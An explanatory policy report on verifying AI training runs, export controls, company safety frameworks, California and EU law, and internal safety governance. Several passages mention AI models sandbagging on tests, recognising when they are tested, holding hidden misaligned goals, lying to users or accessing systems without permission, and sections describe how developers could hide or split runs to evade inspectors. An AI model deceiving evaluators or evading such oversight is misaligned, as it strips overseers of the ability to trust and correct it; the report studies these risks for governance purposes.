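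An inspector can then look for records that fit 50,000 chips running for 56 days. The amounts below assume round figures of $30,000 to buy a chip, $2 an hour to rent one, and 1.4 kilowatts to power one, including cooling and other equipment.

| Record | What should appear | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | 50,000 chips, about $1.5 billion | The developer may rent, or an affiliate may own the chips |
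| Electricity | 70 megawatts for 56 days, about 93 gigawatt-hours | Serving customers uses power too |
| Cloud bills | 67 million chip-hours, about $133 million | A developer that owns its chips pays no rent |

If the meter shows the cluster under full load for 112 days, the developer has to account for the other 56. The cluster could have performed 1.9 × 10^26 operations in those 112 days, almost twice California's threshold.

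Smaller discrepancies are harder to catch. If the chips had averaged 60% of top speed instead of 40%, they would have performed 1.44 × 10^26 operations in the same 56 days. The purchase records and the rent would be identical, and the electricity bill only somewhat higher. An inspector would need the developer's internal logs to tell whether the run had stayed under 10^26 operations.

A large developer can also hide a run more easily. For a company with 500,000 such chips, the 56-day run uses about 1.5% of the year's computing. An inspector could find it in annual totals only if the records were accurate to within that margin. Even perfect totals wouldn't show what kind of model was trained because, as Shavit points out, a useful model and a dangerous one need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data.

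An inspector can visit and count the chips, but this isn't foolproof either. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the company should submit its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors should check them on arrival and test that the machines work. They also suggest asking an owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which would be difficult if the owner no longer had them.

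### Shavit's scheme for checking what the chips did

Shavit's proposal goes further than counting chips. It would let an inspector work out which training run a chip took part in, without seeing the developer's data or model. It works in five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's *firmware* (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware also calculates a *hash*, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce, and stores it where the developer can't alter it.
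2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, containing the settings, the data in the order of use, and versions of the weights saved along the way. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register and examine them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
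4. The developer loads the full record onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there confirms that the record matches the hashes, then repeats short stretches of the training. Starting from one saved version, it should arrive very close to the next. Small hardware differences rule out an exact match.
5. If the record holds up, the software checks it against the rules, for example on total compute, the type of data or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

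The random timing prevents a developer from swapping in a harmless model just before each snapshot. A developer can refuse to cooperate, but Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

The inspectors can get by with surprisingly few chips. If each inspected chip has a chance q of holding evidence, the number n they need for a chance p of catching the run is

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

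Suppose a hidden run occupies 50,000 of a company's 500,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one during that time. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is then about 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. Inspecting 24 randomly chosen chips gives a 90% chance of finding the run.

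Small runs are far more expensive to find. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates these numbers for a 90% chance of detection:

| Size of the run to catch | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 |

A snapshot from early in a run does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size given in the first column. To enforce a limit of 10^26, inspectors would have to plan as if it were 5 × 10^25.

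The scheme assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing very large runs on specialised chips, and that inspectors know about nearly all of those chips. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features. The firmware also needs protection against a developer with unlimited physical access to the chip. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave visible damage, so the scheme needs inspectors as well as software.

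The largest missing piece is a reliable version of step 4. Researchers had studied a related problem, how someone can prove that they trained a particular model, and others had found ways to fool their method. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating developer knows what happened in the run and may be willing to spend more compute on forging the record than on the run. Requiring the developer to commit to its data and settings in advance would help, but in reinforcement learning the data can include the model's own attempts at a task, which don't exist when the run begins. This is a serious weakness in the scheme because reinforcement learning accounts for so much of the recent progress in AI.

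Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. Until someone solves that, owners will need exemptions for some chips, and the guarantee will cover only the chips they submit to monitoring. Shavit acknowledged these limits and presented the scheme as a design with a list of unsolved problems. It is still the clearest account of what a full check would have to include.

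### Verification built into chips

Some of the parts exist. Nvidia has used signed firmware, which a chip will accept only from its manufacturer, to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Many data-centre chips can also prove their identity by signing a message with a secret key.

A check on a chip's location is the method nearest to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, cheap and possible within about a year, though nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. It doesn't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, and it doesn't show what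 a chip is calculating.

Checking the calculation is still mostly a research subject. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at a major machine-learning conference, describes AI verification as a newly emerged field. It lists several proposals, including secure areas inside the chip, small added components that monitor memory traffic, and enclosures that reveal tampering. Its own method collects raw evidence from the data going into and out of a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Someone would still have to determine from that evidence whether the developer followed the rules, and the method applies only to computers that the owner has declared.

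*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, cites a more forceful idea, a firmware design for "offline licensing" that makes a chip need a new digital permit from time to time to keep working. This would turn a reporting rule into a physical limit, but it would also give a great deal of power to the agency or foreign government issuing the permits, since it could switch off other people's computers.

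Even a perfect design would take years to matter, because companies would keep using their existing chips. So most of the near-term methods Avellar and Grunewald recommend are ordinary ones, such as inspections, paperwork and better questions for customers.

### Checks across borders

A regulator can demand records from a company at home and fine it for refusing, but it usually can't do that to a company abroad, and certainly not to another government. People working on this problem often look to nuclear inspections as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries with nuclear power aren't using it to build bombs.

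The comparison is good in two respects. First, the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same chips can train a harmless or dangerous model, so in both cases an inspector has to establish how the owner used the equipment. Second, the equipment comes from few suppliers. According to Belfield, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

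Shavit found that chip inspections might need about as many inspectors as the IAEA, which had 280 in 2021. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 inspections each.

This estimate will become too low over time, because the number of inspections needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips and rises further as smaller runs become dangerous. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to train a dangerous model shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. Finding a run of that size would require about 36 times as many inspections, or more than 8,000 inspectors.

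Stealing uranium also leaves the stock short, whereas a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place. Shavit's scheme is for monitoring how developers create models, and it doesn't help once a copy has left the developer's control.

No AI treaty exists for such inspectors to enforce, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. Inspectors would stay at declared computing sites, and an international body would re-run some of the declared work. The body could also require slower connections between chips, because large training runs need much faster connections than running a finished model does. If it couldn't be confident about a site, the owner would have to switch the chips off. These rules are strict enough that the draft doesn't depend entirely on solving Shavit's open problems, but a country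 would have to accept permanent foreign inspectors in some of its most valuable buildings.

#### The US rule on remote access

In the meantime, the United States is using trade law. Its export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export.

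The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that already served such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on, with an exception for US-based companies.

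Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at a total processing performance of 12,000,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so 750 such chips would reach the threshold. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. The rule therefore starts to apply at about the computing power a customer would need to train a model close to the EU's threshold in a year.

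The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It also applies if a data centre starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive.

But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which can run on the same chips as a language model. A data centre has to find out which of the two its customer is running, the same problem that Shavit's firmware couldn't solve. BIS would also struggle to check many data centres itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap.

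The rule is a narrow tool for AI safety. It controls who gets computing power but doesn't require anyone to report a training run, so an American developer could train a dangerous model without the rule applying. Still, it makes data centres responsible for knowing their customers and puts their future supply of chips at risk if they don't. A similar duty could support a domestic rule on training runs.

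### Split runs, small runs and secrets

Several companies could each contribute a small part of their chips to one run. An inspector who looked at only one company would be unlikely to find the run, and a government could order its companies to take part. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in a country, or in the world, as a single stock, but this requires so many inspections that it works only for the largest runs. A developer could also split a long run into several short ones and report them separately. A rule that every run must begin from random weights that inspectors can reproduce would expose this, but it would need exceptions because developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model.

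Training runs below the reporting threshold are harder to deal with, because a developer who doesn't report them may not be breaking any rule. Requiring a company to report all its large uses of compute, as SB 27 would for a handful of firms, covers some of what a per-model threshold misses.

Each of these checks requires the developer to reveal something, and developers have legitimate secrets. Shavit's hashes and sealed cluster would protect those secrets, but the developer would have to keep records of small runs as well as large ones, since an inspector can't tell from a single snapshot whether the run was small or large. Saving one version of a large model's weights can take terabytes. Shavit notes that companies would accept a 1% increase in their training costs much more readily than a 20% increase, and that in arms control the strictest verification can make countries less likely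 to comply. An agency may learn more from a cheap monthly check that developers tolerate than from a thorough one that they fight in court for years.

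## Writing the safety rules that a developer must follow

An inspector who has found a training run and confirmed its size still needs rules to judge the developer by. So far, developers have written most of those rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. Laws in California and the EU now give these documents some legal force.

Frameworks began as a voluntary practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve had published one, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

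### What a safety framework contains

The company first names the kinds of catastrophe it will look for, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each one, it defines *capability levels*, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The rest of the framework covers the tests for each level, the safeguards each level requires, the conditions for stopping, and the procedure for changing the document.

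Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve in METR's comparison, nine define capability levels, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing for a model's full abilities. A framework without halting conditions does not require the company to hold a model back, whatever the test results.

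The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
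| Capability levels | One written threshold per risk, and two for weapons | Three tiers per risk, but none for manipulation |
| Tests | Anthropic chooses the tests and publishes the evidence every three to six months | Tests before release against preset scores, then an overall judgement |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security, with further goals in a separate roadmap | Measures in proportion to the risk, with a list of security controls |
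| Stopping | Firm promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Changes | The board approves them, and the new text is public by the day it takes effect | The legal department oversees them, and OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days |

Capability levels are difficult to define precisely. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the more exact ones. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If developers normally triple both the amount of compute they use and how efficiently they use it each year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the speed, they would make two years of progress in one,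 a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test, which concerns speed, requires progress to accelerate in absolute terms. If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold, the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the test is met.

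Four months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had judged, in a document from the day before, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both can be true, because the first statement is about the company's overall progress and the second is about a single model. But several of Anthropic's promises, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply only once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold and also decides how to interpret it and when a model has crossed it.

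### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

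Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not matched those measures. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

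Some smaller changes also loosened the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard must withstand, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risks in question. However, the 2026 versions introduced regular public risk reports and gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to demand an outside review.

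OpenAI's April 2025 revision also loosened some rules and tightened others. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical forum post, credited the company with covering the risk that a model with the wrong goals does harm while only OpenAI's staff are using it.

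A promise that depends on competitors is hard for an outsider to check. To show that Anthropic had broken its promise to delay when in the lead, an inspector would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

Frameworks do sometimes place real burdens on developers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, so it needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the new monitoring required about 20% extra compute. The framework was already in place when Astra reached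 the Critical level, but public attention was also intense after the Hugging Face attack, so it's hard to say which did more to bring about the safeguards.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

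The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a framework requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, and the logs record one engineer making a copy alone. Under SB 53 this is a violation of the law and not just an embarrassment, because the company must comply with its own framework. If executives knew about the copy and still announced that the company followed its framework in full, that would be a second violation. The state can prove both violations without showing that anyone was harmed.

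But the company decides how strict the framework is. According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill prescribed no particular standards for the plans, and the final law is similar. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and terms, although the legislature's findings call for "standardized" reporting. The state can enforce a rule like "two people must approve every copy", but it has very little to enforce if the company writes "we apply appropriate access controls", so the duty to comply gives companies an incentive to write vaguely.

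A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. A developer could remove a required test, release the model the next day and disclose the change several weeks later. OpenAI's framework allows the full 30 days. Anthropic has a better rule for its voluntary policy, promising to publish changes by the day they take effect, and lawmakers could easily require this of every developer.

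Having two documents also makes promises found only in the voluntary one harder to enforce. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to comply clearly covers the legal document, but a regulator would have to argue that it covers the voluntary one too, although the ban on misleading statements might help. SB 53 requires the legal document to cover only frontier models, so a developer can leave out any model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

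### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice turns this requirement into ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework, identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and applies safety and security measures. It records the results in a report on each model, assigns responsibility inside the company and reports serious incidents. The Commission receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary.

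The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

The Code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This requirement is probably why OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation, which the company had dropped from its voluntary one. For each risk, the Code calls for measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company therefore has to write down in advance what a more dangerous model could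 do, which makes it harder to change the threshold later without anyone noticing.

OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it for risks such as covert influence campaigns. OpenAI may be right, but an EU official could ask why the document has no tiers where the Code calls for them. A California official would have a weaker case for objecting, because SB 53 leaves the thresholds to the developer.

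### Principles, standards and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific such requirements should be. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are clearer for companies and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles can still apply when circumstances change, but they cost more to enforce because somebody has to judge each case. Lawmakers can choose any level of specificity between the two, and can choose differently for each requirement.

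Protecting model weights from theft is a good example. In this table, a *standard* falls between a principle and a rule. It specifies the result and leaves the method to the developer.

| Form | Possible wording | What an inspector could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "A developer must take good care to protect its weights from theft." | Gross neglect; most other cases turn into a dispute between experts |
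| Standard | "The weights must withstand a skilled criminal group, and an independent team must test this every year." | That there was no test, that the testers reached the weights, or that the developer left the flaw open |
| Rule | "Two people must approve every copy, and no more than 10 gigabytes a day may leave the servers that hold the weights." | A breach, from a single line in a log |

Even a theft might not prove a breach of the principle, since a foreign intelligence service can defeat good security. Under the standard, the developer can argue that the testers were more skilled than any criminal group, or the inspector can argue that they were less skilled. The rule leaves little to argue about, but a company can obey it and still have its weights stolen in a way the rule's writers didn't foresee.

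The numbers in a rule are also easy to get wrong. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, so a rule that limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day would force a thief to spend 80 days copying them. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would cut this to 20 days but would probably reduce the model's quality. Servers that answer customers also send out about 350 gigabytes of text a day, assuming a million tokens a second and four bytes per token. The rule would need an exception for this traffic, and the thief could try to hide the parameters in it.

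Real frameworks mix these forms. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs, all of which an inspector can check. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models automate research reach roughly "SL4". This is a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND that describes which attackers a company can resist. The recommendation is a standard, but Anthropic lists it among the things it thinks the industry should do and doesn't promise to do alone.

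The best way to regulate the security of model weights is probably to set a few exact rules for basic precautions and add a tested standard on top. Computer security is an old field, and it is well established that a company should encrypt valuable files. Tests for whether a model is hiding its abilities are much newer, and an exact rule for those could force developers to keep using a bad test.

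Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This approach requires regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to urgently build up their own expertise. The recommendation also depends on several assumptions, among them that safety practices are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. SB 53 gives developers the freedom they recommend, but California has not yet built the close supervision that the approach requires.

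### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in older industries, such as offshore oil, already require safety cases. A developer can complete a checklist of precautions and still have a dangerous model. The checklist might show that the developer tested whether the model could help make a weapon. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why the result is reassuring, for example by giving reasons to believe that the test covered the hard steps and that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

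Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about models with unintended goals. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support the one about misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and direct tests of the model. The report also covers limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

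This layout lets a critic see how much depends on each piece of evidence. Suppose a developer relies on three checks, each of which would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If the checks fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if a model that can detect one test can detect them all, the probability could be as high as 20%, and a checklist would show three passes in both cases.

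OpenAI similarly records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An inspector can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

Anthropic moved from lists of required controls to arguments because it found the lists too rigid for future models. But a long, well-written argument can be persuasive even when it is wrong, and the company chooses which evidence to present. A safety case therefore needs an expert reader with the power to reject it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and writes that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. At present, people inside the company make the final judgement on its own reports.

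### Letting companies write their own rules

An obvious objection is that companies are assessing themselves with billions of dollars at stake. The changes to both frameworks show that a promise can weaken as it becomes expensive to keep. According to the forum post on OpenAI's 2025 revision, the sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment". A company can do almost anything and still comply with a document like that.

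A company that sets itself a demanding goal usually also judges whether it has met it. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific and ambitious, which counts in favor of the approach, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success.

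Supporters of letting developers write their own rules reply that nobody else knows enough to do it. Developers see new abilities first and invent most of the safeguards, and an agency that wrote detailed rules in 2024 would by now be enforcing some that made no sense. This reasoning underlies the "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined and SB 53 put into law. Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Making companies publish their practices and the evidence behind them is meant to produce the knowledge that later rules will need.

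The reply is convincing about methods, since a developer probably does know best how to test its model for hacking skills. But that knowledge doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the dollar value of the damage, but it doesn't set the probability of catastrophe at which a developer has to stop. Each company sets that limit for itself, in terms such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently". A better division of responsibility would let developers propose the methods, while a public body sets the required level of safety and can reject a framework that falls short.

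### California's proposed baseline standards

California is considering writing minimum standards for "all AI companies" instead of leaving each one to choose its own. Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, and the recommendations came out on 18 November. The plan he announced would also require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state could itself order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

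SB 53's worst weakness is that a company can comply by writing a vague framework and following it. A baseline would address this weakness and would also cover developers below SB 53's compute threshold.

These are still only recommendations, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Somebody also has to write the standards. A possible candidate is a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, named in the title of *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that Newsom has since signed.

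The hardest part of the proposal is applying it to all developers. A ten-person startup can encrypt its weights and keep access logs with little effort, but a safety case as long as Anthropic's could occupy its whole staff for months. A baseline for every developer will probably have to consist of a few exact rules that are easy to follow, with safety cases required only of the companies whose models could do the most harm.

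## Making safety decisions inside the company

The developer's own staff are the first to apply safety rules, even when someone else wrote them. They decide whether a bad test result is serious enough to stop a training run or delay a release, often before anyone outside the company knows there is a problem. A lot therefore depends on which staff make these decisions and whether anyone can overrule a manager who wants to go ahead.

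### Who decides what

Banks and other large companies commonly split this kind of work between separate groups, and an AI developer can do the same. The *builders* train the model and run the everyday controls, such as software that raises an alarm when a model tries to access a system without permission. The *checkers* test the model and compare the results with the company's safety framework. *Internal audit* examines whether both groups did what they reported, for example by picking twenty alarms from the log and tracing what happened after each one. A *board committee* of directors who don't work for the company receives reports from all three groups and, if it has real power, can overrule the chief executive.

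The developer needs separate groups because the people building the model want to finish it. Even if they are honest, they may interpret an ambiguous result in the way that lets them continue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it begins using one internally, and before it releases one commercially. This table shows one way to divide the decisions at those three points.

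| Stage | Builders | Checkers | Internal audit | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Propose the run, and pause it if an alarm goes off | Agree the tests in advance, and order a pause if a result crosses a limit | Confirms that alarms reached the checkers | Approves the largest runs, and decides whether a paused run may resume |
| Internal deployment | Request access for named staff and tasks | Test the model, and limit which systems it can reach | Confirms that staff keep to the limits | Approves the first use of any high-risk model |
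| Release | Propose a date and safeguards | Recommend yes or no in writing | Confirms that the tests and repairs took place | Makes the final decision if the risk is high or the checkers object |

Internal deployment is the easiest of these decisions to miss. A public release has a launch date and a publicity plan, but internal use can begin when one engineer connects a new model to the company's code. The company has to define in advance what counts as internal use, or employees won't know when to ask for approval.

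The committee's power depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. If a release goes ahead unless the directors object, management can get its way by sending them the papers late, whereas requiring their signature gives management a reason to send the papers early. The directors should also hear from the checkers and auditors directly, because a chief executive who passes on their reports can soften them. Directors may meet only a few times a year, so someone has to be able to act between meetings. A sensible arrangement would let the head of safety pause a run immediately but allow only the committee to lift the pause.

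A company can have all these groups and still undermine them by scheduling the launch too soon after testing begins. Suppose the launch date is 1 October, the tests take three weeks, and repairing and retesting the model takes another four. If the checkers receive the finished model on 1 September, they report on 22 September and can't confirm a repair until 20 October. A serious finding would delay the launch, so the checkers will be under pressure to call it minor. An auditor can look for signs of this, such as tests that finish after the launch announcement, exceptions that managers keep renewing, or a committee that has never refused anything.

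### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to a structure somewhat like the one above. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

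Each company made four commitments:

1. It will run internal controls during training and deployment that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It will give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
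3. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

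These commitments concern repairs, and none gives anyone explicit power to stop a training run or a release. A company could find that a model lies to its users, schedule a repair for the following month, release the model in the meantime and argue that it had kept its word. The accord also doesn't divide decisions between training, internal use and release, so each company can divide them as it likes.

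The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on the dates below. The dates come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
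| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since on 1 January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the auditor may start up to a month before any minimum standards exist and, as Stan points out, has no deadline for finishing.

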